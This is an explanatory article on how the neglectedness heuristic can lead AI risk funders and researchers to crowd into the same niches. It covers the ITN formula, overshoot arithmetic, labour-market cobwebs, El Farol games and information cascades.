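# Herding of funders and researchers into neglected AI risk niches

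## How neglectedness came to guide AI risk funding and careers

AI risk work is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, for instance if people lose control of autonomous systems or a small group uses them to seize power. The field contains many niches, which are small, named areas such as interpretability (the study of how AI systems work on the inside) or the welfare of AI systems. Funders and researchers often choose among these niches partly by neglectedness, or how few resources already go to a problem. They expect the next dollar or worker to do more good on a problem that has fewer resources.

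The advice to go where few others are works well for one person when everybody else stays put, but it can fail if everyone follows it. Suppose a popular website names a niche with ten researchers in it, and two hundred readers each work out that an eleventh would be very valuable. They are right, but if they all join, only one of them will be the eleventh. People in the field disagree about how often this happens. The answer depends a good deal on what "neglected" means and how people find out which niches qualify.

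### The formula

The rule comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that grew into the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). "ITN" stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt expressed the idea mathematically in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, adopted his version.

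In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, importance and tractability go by the names "scale" and "solvability", and each factor is a ratio. Write G for the good done, P for the percentage of the problem that the work solves, I for the percentage by which resources rise, and U for the number of extra units of resources, where a unit can be a dollar or a year of somebody's work. Then:

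- Scale = G ÷ P
- Solvability = P ÷ I
- Neglectedness = I ÷ U

When the three ratios multiply together, P and I each appear once on top and once underneath, so they cancel:

(G ÷ P) × (P ÷ I) × (I ÷ U) = G ÷ U

The remaining quantity is the problem's marginal value, the good that the next dollar or worker does, as opposed to the average one. The neglectedness ratio depends only on the resources already in place. An extra $100,000 is a 10% increase for a niche that receives $1 million a year and a 1% increase for one that receives $10 million.

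In *Against neglectedness*, the forum writer Arepo (2017) objected that the formula just restates "good done per extra person or dollar", since any made-up quantity would cancel in the same way. Arepo is right about the algebra. Splitting the estimate into factors is only worthwhile if they are easier to estimate than the whole, and some are harder than others. 80,000 Hours considers solvability the hardest of the three to score, because it requires a forecast, whereas neglectedness mostly requires a count. According to a forum explainer, *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, very few people try to solve the equation at all. Neglectedness may therefore often get more weight in practice than it has in the formula.

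In the scoring system that 80,000 Hours built on the formula, every two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with 1,000 full-time staff scores 6 for neglectedness, one with 100 scores 8, and one with ten scores 10. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their total scores differ by four or more. So if two niches are similar in scale and solvability, a difference between ten people and 1,000 is enough for 80,000 Hours to rank the smaller one higher with reasonable confidence, at least before the "common sense" adjustments it also recommends.

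### Why the next dollar does less

Additional resources do more good in a neglected field only if returns diminish as resources grow. The usual argument that they do is that people take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children, for example, is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor can add less.

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. Let r be the resources in a niche and a be a number that reflects how important and tractable the niche is. The total value of the work is then

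V = a·ln(r)

and the value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve:

dV/dr = a/r

The next dollar is worth a/1,000,000 in a niche with $1 million and a/10,000,000 in one with $10 million, so it does ten times as much good in the smaller niche. Each doubling of resources adds a·ln(2), or about 0.69a, whatever the starting size. Of the three ratios, solvability stays constant as a niche grows, and the fall in marginal value comes entirely from the fall in neglectedness.

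Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, has applied this reasoning to its own funding. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Berger (2024), wrote that where data are unclear the organisation treats returns as "logarithmic by default", so that 1% less funding makes marginal opportunities about 1% more cost-effective. Berger was discussing the collapse in late 2022 of the FTX Future Fund, a large donor to work on global catastrophic risks. Berger's team had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually. Its collapse cut their estimate of future funding by more than half, and they inferred that the next dollar would do more than twice as much good as they had thought. The r in this calculation was a forecast of what another donor would give, which was, in Berger's words, very wrong. Under a/r, an error in r makes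 the estimated value of the next dollar wrong by the same factor.

The logarithmic model assumes that returns fall fairly steeply. In a more general model, the value of the next dollar is proportional to r^−η, where η (eta) sets how fast returns fall and η = 1 is the logarithmic case. ABlank (2024), in *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, notes that Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 in 2021 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. At that value, a tenfold increase in funding reduces the value of the next dollar to about 42% of what it was, so the next dollar is worth about 2.4 times as much in the $1 million niche as in the $10 million niche, rather than ten times as much.

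ABlank also explains where η comes from. If opportunities follow a Pareto distribution (a few superb ones and a long tail of mediocre ones), η depends on how quickly the number of opportunities grows as a funder lowers its standards. A funder who accepts half the cost-effectiveness can place twice as much money in the logarithmic case, and more than six times as much with η = 0.375. Replying to the post, Cotton-Barratt leaned towards the logarithmic case for research breakthroughs but thought the lower η might suit research funding, because there could be any amount of mediocre research to fund. ABlank did not claim to know which distribution fits any real cause.

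Some problems may not fit either curve. Arepo describes "clustered value problems", where nearly all the good comes when the last piece is finished. Arepo's possible example is getting AI right, if anything short of perfection would still be disastrous. Early work on such a problem is worth no more than late work, so a low headcount is a poor guide to marginal value.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

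In everyday use the word covers at least three different claims.

Calling a problem neglected can mean that few resources go to it in absolute terms, as in the 80,000 Hours formula. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control (making AI systems act as intended, and limiting the damage if they don't) at around 1,000. Such counts depend on who is included. In a forum discussion of the earlier 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, its writer explained that the profile's headcount covered only people working directly on AI safety, which excluded people still training for such work as well as the writer.

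"Neglected" can also mean that a problem gets less than it deserves. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding. A problem can be neglected in this sense and still receive a lot of money, as tuberculosis research does at $800 million a year.

The remaining claim is that the problem gets fewer resources than another option the same donor or worker might realistically choose.

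Without a fixed comparison, almost any cause can be called neglected, because almost every cause has less funding than it would in an ideal world and less than some related field. The 1,000 people working on alignment and control seem few beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest each year in building more powerful AI, but many beside the people working to prevent the use of AI to concentrate power, whom 80,000 Hours counts only in the tens. Both comparisons are accurate, but only the second helps someone choose between those two fields, and neither helps someone choose between two kinds of alignment research.

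Defining a problem narrowly can also make it look more pressing than it is. If a field of 1,000 people is divided into twenty equal niches, each niche has 50 people and looks twenty times as neglected as the field. But if the niches matter equally, each also has a twentieth of the field's scale, so the case for working on it is no stronger. The mistake is to count only the people in the niche while using the scale of all AI risk. 80,000 Hours warns against this, and also warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by changing how it is defined. AI risk has many overlapping labels, so it can be divided in many ways.

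Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, treats the number of people or dollars already devoted to a cause as a proxy for how many promising interventions remain. The number matters only because a well-funded cause has probably used up its best ones. The proxy works when others stay away for bad reasons, such as not caring about future generations, but misleads when they stay away because they looked and found little to do.

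How neglected a field is also depends on which resource is counted. Berger observed in 2024 that AI risk had become much less neglected in public attention, while little philanthropic money besides his organisation's went to it. Similarly, a niche could have plenty of money but too few people. Replying to Arepo's essay, a commenter from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. On that measure, quadrupling a field's funding doubles what one more worker adds to its effective resources.

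### Who applies the rule

Large foundations and grantmaking organisations direct much of the money. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building that year.

Donor advisers choose or recommend grants for wealthy people. For example, Longview Philanthropy offers donors of more than $100,000 access to a Frontier AI Fund and a Digital Sentience Fund, according to its post *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview sends these funds' reports to donors privately, so other funders cannot easily see what has already received money.

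Regranting programmes give a budget to outside grantmakers, who pick the recipients. Training fellowships such as MATS place newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months and so influence which topics the next cohort takes up. Safety teams inside AI companies, such as Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, work on the companies' own models. Academics choose topics under different pressures, since they need publications, students and grants from bodies that may not know the ITN framework.

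These actors do not judge independently. Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. The more information and reasoning two advisers share, the less a donor learns from hearing the second recommendation.

### How a niche gets declared neglected

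The label "neglected" spreads through a handful of public channels rather than coming from an official body. The most visible channel is the problem profile, an article that makes the case for working on one problem. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced a new profile on AI-enabled power grabs and placed it near the top of its list. The profile narrowed an older entry on "stable totalitarianism" to scenarios in which people use AI to concentrate power. 80,000 Hours suggested that the area was so neglected that working on it might be even more important than working on AI takeover. It also warned that the problem could turn out to be less pressing "as more people dive into the issue".

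In its current career guide, 80,000 Hours looks for the next such area. It argues that AI safety has become less neglected, so there may be stranger, more niche issues that resemble AI safety in 2015, and that finding one "ahead of the crowd" could let a reader have even more impact. Its candidates include the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment (the worry that economic and military competition could push human interests aside even if AI systems do as their users intend). But the guide is widely read, so its readers are themselves a crowd. 80,000 Hours recognizes this difficulty, and advises large groups to think about the ideal spread of people across problems and individuals to weigh their own skills heavily.

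Job listings can also steer people, though not always because of neglectedness. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), 80,000 Hours said it would stop posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its reason was that rapid AI progress had raised the expected impact of AI work relative to work in those fields, which is a judgement about importance.

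Funders announce niches through requests for proposals, which are public invitations to apply for grants on listed topics. In early 2024, Open Philanthropy had one open for tests of AI agents and another for research on forecasting the effects of language models. Its 2025 request on technical AI safety offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Applicants can see from such a list what the funder wants, but not how many other people are applying on the same topic.

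Coefficient Giving can also open a whole fund. Its staff begin with a shallow investigation, in which they interview experts and ask who else works on the problem. If the area looks promising, they write a longer review and sometimes make exploratory grants before hiring a leader and committing money for several years. Coefficient Giving says this commitment signals seriousness to other funders and can make a neglected area a legitimate priority. Opening a fund also makes the area less neglected. When Coefficient Giving launched a fund against lead poisoning in 2024, philanthropic spending on the problem stood at $10–15 million a year, and the fund more than tripled it within a year. On the a/r rule, the next dollar was then worth less than a third as much as before. Further giving can still be an excellent use of money, and Coefficient Giving periodically re-examines its funds in case an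 area has become crowded.

Landscape reports and forum posts also direct people to neglected work, and they take less effort to produce. A landscape report surveys the field, lists possible projects and records which organisations already work on each, so readers take a short list of organisations as a reason to join in. A forum post requires only one person with an argument. The forum's page on *Neglectedness* collects dozens, including a March 2022 question about whether AI safety was still neglected, one from 2023 about what it would look like if it no longer were, and one from December 2024 about which areas of alignment research are largely ignored. Such a post reflects how many people were working on a problem when it was written, and that number may have changed by the time a reader acts on it a year later.

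## The case that a shared rule sends too many to the same place

In a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a student raised a worry about career advice. At a conference in the Netherlands the year before, the student had met many people training for AI research, some of whom had switched into machine learning from unrelated fields. 80,000 Hours had recommended this path because research groups said they could not find enough talent. It had also begun to promote operations management as a neglected skill, and an operations workshop at a London conference drew so many people that the organisers had to add a room. Of the more than a hundred early-career people the student had met, only one was working towards better decision-making in institutions, another problem on 80,000 Hours' list.

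The student worried mainly about timing. Many of the new recruits would not be ready for years, and until then the shortage would persist and the advice would keep attracting people. Eventually they would all compete for the same few jobs. People who looked only for neglected areas would crowd into the few best-known ones. The student therefore asked 80,000 Hours to publish figures on where people were heading, so that readers could find neglected areas that other readers weren't choosing.

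A member of 80,000 Hours' staff liked the idea and had once planned something similar, but doubted that the organisation's data were good enough, because the people it advised were not typical of the movement. A useful count would also have to include people outside the movement and allow for how likely each person was to succeed and how soon. The staff member also thought that AI policy and technical AI safety could both take many more people before returns fell much. Another commenter pointed out that 80,000 Hours already compared supply with demand when it recommended careers. But new supply takes years to appear, and 80,000 Hours could see little of it while it was forming.

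The student was describing herding, in which many actors make the same choice because they copy one another or apply the same rule to the same information. Copying and prestige may make herding worse, but it can happen without them. Even when everyone reasons independently, uses accurate figures and sincerely wants to do the most good, the group can overshoot, meaning that people or money keep entering a niche after the next worker or dollar would do more good elsewhere.

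### Ten funders and one gap

Suppose a niche has $1 million and the value of its work is a·ln(r), as in the logarithmic model, where r is its funding in millions of dollars. Additional money there produces value at a rate of a/r per million, while money spent elsewhere produces a constant 0.1a per million. The niche should therefore grow until a/r = 0.1a, or r = 10, which leaves a funding gap of $9 million.

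Ten funders, each with $9 million to give, read the same description of this niche. Each correctly works out the funding gap and gives enough to fill it. The niche's funding rises by $90 million to $91 million, where the next dollar is worth a/91 per million, about a ninth of what it would be worth elsewhere.

The $90 million has produced a·ln(91), or about 4.5a. If only $9 million had gone into the niche and the other $81 million had gone elsewhere, the total would have been

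a·ln(10) + 81 × 0.1a ≈ 2.3a + 8.1a = 10.4a

The first $9 million does a lot of good in the niche. The remaining $81 million adds only about 2.2a there but could have added 8.1a elsewhere.

The ten funders would even have done better to ignore the niche, since $90 million spent elsewhere produces 9a. The table shows how the result changes with the number of funders when each has $9 million.

| Funders | Size of niche if all fill the gap | Value if all fill the gap | Value if only $9m enters | Value if nobody enters |
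|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | 2.3a | 2.3a | 0.9a |
| 2 | $19m | 2.9a | 3.2a | 1.8a |
| 4 | $37m | 3.6a | 5.0a | 3.6a |
| 10 | $91m | 4.5a | 10.4a | 9.0a |

If only one funder spots the gap, it more than doubles the good its money does. If four spot it, the advantage disappears, and if five or more do, they would do more good if none of them had heard of the niche.

The loss disappears if the funders give in turn and can see earlier gifts. The first gives $9 million, the second finds $10 million already there and gives elsewhere, and so do the other eight. It also disappears if all ten give at once but each gives only a tenth of the gap, or $0.9 million. To do that, each funder needs to know only roughly how many others are making the same calculation. If all ten wrongly believe that there are only five of them, each gives $1.8 million and the niche reaches $19 million. The total is then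 about 10.1a, less than 3% below the best possible. So most of the loss in the example comes from funders ignoring each other, and fairly little would come from misjudging how many there are.

Funders who do think about one another can make the opposite mistake. If each of the ten assumes that another will fund the niche, none of them does, and the total is 9a. That is 1.4a short of the best outcome, whereas the rush into the niche falls 5.9a short. Too little entry could easily be the worse mistake if the niche were worth far more to begin with, or if fewer funders were looking at it.

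The loss also depends on how quickly returns fall. Suppose η is 0.375 instead of the logarithmic model's 1, and the best size for the niche is still $10 million. If ten funders each put in $9 million, the last dollar does about 44% of the good it would do elsewhere. The group still loses about 36% of the value it could have produced, compared with 57% in the logarithmic case.

### Sixty trainees for fifty posts

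Funders can overshoot within a single grant round. Researchers choosing careers take longer to overshoot, but they have less chance to notice in time, because the figures newcomers look at don't include people still in training.

Suppose a niche has 50 open posts. Training takes two years, and 30 people start each year as long as any posts are open. By the time the first of them takes a post, 60 people have started training, all of whom saw the same 50 vacancies.

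| Year | People who start | People who finish | Posts still open | Trained people without a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 40 |

In year 2 the first arrivals fill 30 posts, but 20 remain open, so another 30 people start training. By year 4, 90 people have trained for 50 posts. Newcomers could have avoided this by subtracting everyone already in training from the number of vacancies. Then 30 would have started in year 0, 20 in year 1 and nobody after that.

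The number of people who start training before anyone finishes is the yearly intake multiplied by the length of training. At 30 people a year, that is 180 people for a six-year doctorate but only seven or eight for a three-month fellowship. So the risk of overcrowding is greatest in niches that need long preparation, and may be very small in niches that experienced researchers can join after a few weeks of reading.

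People make this kind of mistake even when the information is in front of them. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) had volunteers play the Beer Distribution Game, a simulation in which managers order stock that arrives after a delay. The players' inventories swung widely because they did not allow for orders they had placed but not yet received. Sterman compares them to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because he is still hungry, stops only when the first dish arrives, and ends up with more dinners than he needs. Most of the players blamed outside events for the swings.

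Someone choosing a career has no record of what other people have decided. Sterman notes that participants in a decentralised market may not know one another's plans, so they cannot subtract the supply already on its way even if they know they should.

### Shortages and gluts of engineers

Economists have studied the same pattern in ordinary labour markets, where the signal is the wage. They call it a cobweb, after the shape it traces on a supply and demand diagram. Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied the model to American engineers, and the National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* explains how it works.

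Demand for engineers suddenly rises, as it did when the United States set up NASA in 1958. Since a new engineer takes about four years to train, employers can only compete for the existing ones, so wages jump and employers complain of a shortage. The high wages attract students, who graduate four years later. Wages then drop, people start to talk of a glut, and enrolment falls, which leads to the next shortage.

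80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, which draws on a textbook by the economist George Borjas, explains the cycle with two assumptions. Training takes time, and students choose based on what engineers earn now, even though they will be paid what engineers earn when they graduate. 80,000 Hours advises readers to look at average wages over many years instead of current wages. That is sensible for a would-be engineer but harder in AI risk, where many niches are too new to have a history of shortages and gluts.

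Petroleum engineering shows how hard it can be for anyone to stop the cycle alone. In their *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (2018), Freeman and Salzman describe what happened when demand for these engineers rose in the early 2000s after decades of little hiring. Entry-level wages went up, and within two or three years the number of graduates began to climb. By 2015 it was five times its 2005–2006 level. Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, saw the danger and tried to hold back, but other departments admitted the students instead. Universities were producing more graduates than the industry was hiring just as oil prices fell. Because the fall in demand added to the surplus, it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the rush itself.

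Biomedical research is a closer parallel to AI risk because a funder supplied much of the demand. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to $28.1 billion in 2004. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that a 1% rise in biomedical scientists' relative wages was associated with a rise of about 3.4% in new graduate enrolments. Enrolments followed the NIH's funding of students even more closely, with each extra traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship bringing in about one extra student that same year. A biomedical PhD usually takes more than five years, so many of these students finished just as the funding stopped growing. From 2006, the number of new PhDs generally exceeded the growth in related jobs.

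The finding about student funding matters for AI risk because funders in that field also pay for fellowships and training programmes. A funded training place attracts applicants much more immediately than a vacancy several years away. If a funder pays for 100 places in response to a shortage of 50 researchers, applicants may well fill all of them, and they can't infer from the number of places how many jobs there will be.

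Economists disagree about how short-sighted students are. In a thesis, Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis for 1948–1972, extended it to 1986, and found that the cobweb model tracked engineering enrolments accurately. But Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly forecast future demand also fits American data reasonably well. The difference matters because forward-looking students dampen the cycle. According to the National Academies, the market reaches balance sooner when students look further ahead or when employers can find engineers without lengthy training. The growth of temporary visas for skilled immigrants after 1990 let employers do this, which made the cycles faster and wage changes smaller.

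When too many engineers apply for jobs, their wages fall, which discourages others from entering the field. AI risk lacks this safeguard, because a niche does not automatically lose the label "neglected" when it fills up. Salaries may not correct the crowding either, because people who choose a niche for its impact may accept low pay or spend years looking for work before they give up.

### A forecast that everyone shares

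Even with no training lag, people can make a forecast wrong by acting on it. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), by the economist Brian Arthur, illustrates this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In Arthur's version, 100 people decide separately each week whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They cannot consult one another and know only the attendance in previous weeks.

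If everyone expects a quiet night, all 100 go and the bar is packed, but if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes. So no forecast that everyone shares can come true unless it is exactly at the threshold. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, a commentary on Arthur's paper, Kets concludes that any stable pattern must involve lasting differences between people.

Calling a niche neglected amounts to forecasting a quiet night, and the forecast fails in the same way if enough people act on it.

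Arthur's simulations, however, provide the best reason to doubt that overshoot is common. Arthur gave each simulated person several methods of predicting attendance at the bar, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", drawn at random from a pool of several dozen. Each person acted on whichever method had been most accurate so far. Attendance varied from week to week, but its average always settled at 60. Whenever too many people expected a crowd, the bar was quiet, and more people switched to methods that had predicted a quiet night.

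The people in the simulation had no leader and made no agreements, but they used a variety of methods to predict attendance. Arthur notes that the result would not hold if every predictor gave a figure below 60, because all 100 people would then turn up every week. A community in which everyone relies on neglectedness could be closer to that case than to the simulation.

Physicists later turned El Farol into the minority game, which lets us work out how much variety is enough. Moro's *The Minority Game* describes a version in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player remembers which side won the last m rounds and has a few fixed strategies for choosing a side based on that record. The player uses the strategy that has worked best so far.

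With a memory of m rounds, only 2^m strategies are completely different from one another. If m = 2 there are just four, so among 301 players large groups end up with much the same strategy and switch sides together. The losing side is then far larger than it would be if everyone tossed a coin. Once 2^m is more than about a third of the number of players, the players do better than coin-tossers, because groups with opposite strategies partly cancel each other out. With a very large m, they do about as well as coin-tossers. The outcome therefore depends on the number of distinct methods relative to the number of players, and adding more people who all use the same method makes it worse.

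Moro also reports simulations in which Cavagna replaced the true record of past winners with a random one. The players still all reacted to the same record, and the swings were just as large as before. By analogy, a widely read list of neglected niches could bunch people together even if its author had chosen the niches badly, and they would then all make the same mistake.

Laboratory experiments with real people are more encouraging. In a market entry game, players decide each round whether to enter a market that pays less as more people enter. In earlier experiments, the average number of entrants came close to the number that the market could support. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, ran the game for 100 rounds to see whether players would also sort themselves into regular entrants and regular non-entrants. Players who could see what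 each individual had chosen did so fairly quickly. Those who saw only the total number of entrants took about as long as those who saw only their own payoff, and began to sort themselves only near the end.

The request for public figures in 2019 may be better met by a list of who is going where than by a total. But the players in these experiments made the same decision 100 times, and a bad choice affected only one round. Someone who spends two years retraining may get only one or two attempts.

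### When overshoot is likely

Overshoot can happen only if the gap is small compared with the people or money that might go into it. Ten funders with $0.9 million each cannot overfill a gap of $9 million, however badly they coordinate. The 80,000 Hours staff member who replied in 2019 in effect made this point about AI policy and technical safety as a whole. The overshoot argument applies better to a small niche within those fields than to the fields as a whole.

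The case also requires potential entrants to respond to a common signal, and there is good evidence that many of them at least share a rule. Open Philanthropy stated that, all else being equal, it prefers causes that get less attention from others. The forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* quotes this statement to dispute the reasoning behind it. In *tlevin's quick takes*, the forum user tlevin remarks that the concept of neglectedness is, ironically, not neglected, and considers it heavily overused.

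Michael Dickens came across the shared rule while writing a landscape report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had commissioned a search for neglected projects. Dickens decided not to look for them in technical safety research, partly because there were already "many grantmakers who seek out neglected technical research directions". Dickens mentions recent calls for proposals from four of these grantmakers: the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

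This is evidence that funders ask the same question, which is weaker than evidence that they reach the same answer. Four funders could all look for neglected directions and find different ones. Dickens also responded in a way that prevents herding, by going elsewhere after seeing that others were searching an area. But Dickens again chose the alternatives, policy advocacy and AI's effects on animals, largely because they were neglected, and the report gave all its readers the same four top project ideas. If enough readers take up those ideas, those projects will become crowded instead.

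Differences between people weaken the common signal. One commenter on the 2019 post argued that people are not interchangeable, and that because becoming an expert is so hard, they should look for work they love and worry less about coordination. Another replied that many people could come to enjoy several different careers, and that for them it matters which will be short of people in a few years. Relying on personal fit can also lead to crowding. If a thousand people each correctly conclude that they would be good at interpretability, there can still be too many of them. *What Competition?*, a study of company founders, people who had considered founding a company, and participants in a market-entry experiment, found that they based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition.

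Gifts made in turn cause no overshoot if each funder can see the earlier ones. Overshoot occurs when actors commit at the same time, as when several funders read a report in the same month, or when their choices take years to become visible, as with doctoral training. A request for proposals with a single deadline can cause overshoot among applicants, because they all apply before seeing what the others have proposed.

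Commitments also have to stay hidden long enough that others cannot adjust to them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives public estimates of full-time staff for individual lines of research, such as the use of lightweight interpretability tools on practical safety problems. These estimates help a newcomer account for people already at work, but they don't cover the student who has just chosen a thesis topic or the donor who has privately promised a grant, which are the commitments a newcomer most needs to account for.

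Finally, lasting harm depends on how hard it is to leave a niche. If the ten funders in the example made one-year grants, they could see the $91 million total and move most of the money the following year. If they had promised five years of support, or the money had paid for staff with no other source of income, correction would be slow and painful. Something like this has happened in biomedical research, where Blume-Kohout and Clack report that the oversupply of PhDs lengthened the typical period in temporary postdoctoral jobs and lowered relative starting wages, and that many graduates took work outside scientific research. Many AI safety skills are probably easier to transfer. An interpretability researcher who can run experiments on large language models may be able to move to a neighbouring niche in weeks, in which case some overshoot would do little harm.

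The arithmetic doesn't show that these conditions hold in any given niche. The figures of $9 million and 50 posts are invented, and nobody knows the right size of a real niche that precisely. Rapid growth doesn't prove that a niche has overshot either. A niche that grows from ten people to two hundred has too many if it had room for fifty, but still far too few if it had room for a thousand.

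## The case that crowding comes from copying, credit and ease

In the overshoot examples, everyone sincerely looked for the place where the next dollar or worker would do the most good, and they overshot because too many of them looked at once. A rival, less generous explanation is that people crowd into a niche because others are already there, because the work earns credit or because it is easy to start, and that "neglected" is just the reason they give.

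The two accounts call for different remedies, because people who really want to avoid a crowd will change course when they learn that a niche is full, but those who are following the crowd may be encouraged.

### Copying earlier grants

Copying can make sense for the person who does it. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A.

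The second person works out that the first must have had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own for B, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up in A, although together they have overwhelming evidence for B.

This is an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which later actors follow earlier ones and disregard their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such runs go wrong. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and they see what earlier people did but not why. Grants are often similar, because other donors can see who received money and how much, but seldom what doubts the funder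 had.

In this example, 21 funders consider the same new niche one after another. Each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the niche is worthwhile, then investigates. An investigation gives the right answer 70% of the time. A funder gives money if the niche seems more likely than not to be worthwhile, and tosses a coin if the chances are even. In the table, only the first funder's investigation is favourable.

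| Funder | Own finding | Earlier grants it sees | Estimated chance that the niche is worthwhile | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable | 0 | 70% | Gives |
| 2 | Unfavourable | 1 | 50% | Tosses a coin and gives |
| 3 | Unfavourable | 2 | 57% | Gives |
| 4 | Unfavourable | 3 | 57% | Gives |
| 21 | Unfavourable | 20 | 57% | Gives |

The third funder can tell that the first had a favourable finding. The second either had one too or tossed a coin, so its grant counts for less. After seeing one grant, a second funder would give 85% of the time if the niche were worthwhile and 65% of the time if it were not. The third funder's odds are therefore

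(0.70 ÷ 0.30) × (0.85 ÷ 0.65) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 1.31

where the last term is its own unfavourable finding. Odds of 1.31 to 1 amount to a chance of 57%, so it gives. It would also have given after a favourable finding, so the fourth funder learns nothing from the third grant and does the same sum. The last funder sees twenty grants, but they contain no more evidence than the first two did. If the funders had shown one another their findings, they would have put the chance that the niche was worthwhile at less than one in a million.

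That sequence is unusually unlucky, but a cascade can go wrong without such bad luck. When each investigation is right 70% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives about a 25% chance of a wrong cascade. If 21 funders pooled their findings and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

A well-informed leader can make the problem worse. In the model, if the first person's evidence is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person defers to the first, and so does everyone after her. Later people would be better off with a leader slightly less reliable than they are, because the second person would then act on her own evidence and add to what the others know. This is a concern in a field where one foundation supplies much of the money and smaller donors can see what it funds.

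Other conditions in AI risk also favour copying. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years. Most of this capital depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet opportunities. Grantees also use earlier support to attract more. *Forethought has room for more funding*, for example, cites Forethought's endorsements from Longview and Coefficient Giving, though an endorsement reveals much less than the evaluation behind it.

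Even so, cascades alone are unlikely to overfill a niche if funders pay attention to how much money it has. Banerjee assumes that a restaurant is just as good when it is full, and acknowledges that the model may overstate herding where rewards fall as more people make the same choice. Suppose the niche in the table started with $1 million and the first two grants added $1 million each. Those grants slightly less than double the third funder's estimate of the chance that the niche is worthwhile, from 30% to 57%. But they also triple the niche's money, so if returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does a third as much good. On balance, the earlier grants should discourage the third funder.

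Funders can also vary the size of their grants. Banerjee conjectures that cascades are less likely when people can choose how much to invest, because others can then infer how confident each investor was. A student either starts a doctorate or doesn't, so copying may be a bigger problem in career choices than in grantmaking.

Cascades are also easy to break. Because everyone after the first few people adds no evidence, one new public fact can outweigh what looks like the judgement of a whole community. In a numerical example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time and 1,000 people choose in turn. They settle on the right choice 81% of the time if no public information arrives, 86% if one piece arrives on average, and 98% if ten do. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a hybrid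 corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much. Two years later the share was down to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. If people have joined a niche mainly by copying, a single frank evaluation could make them leave just as quickly.

### A label that nobody has to withdraw

People keep repeating the label "neglected" in grant applications, talks and forum posts, usually without a date or a number, so it can persist after it stops being true.

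Many people benefit from calling a niche neglected. An applicant who does so implies that a grant there would do an unusual amount of good. A funder can present a grant as foresight. A newcomer can do what colleagues admire and still feel independent-minded. The organisations already in the niche know best how many people work there, but they also have the most to gain from further money. All of them can use the label without lying, because almost any niche is small compared with something else.

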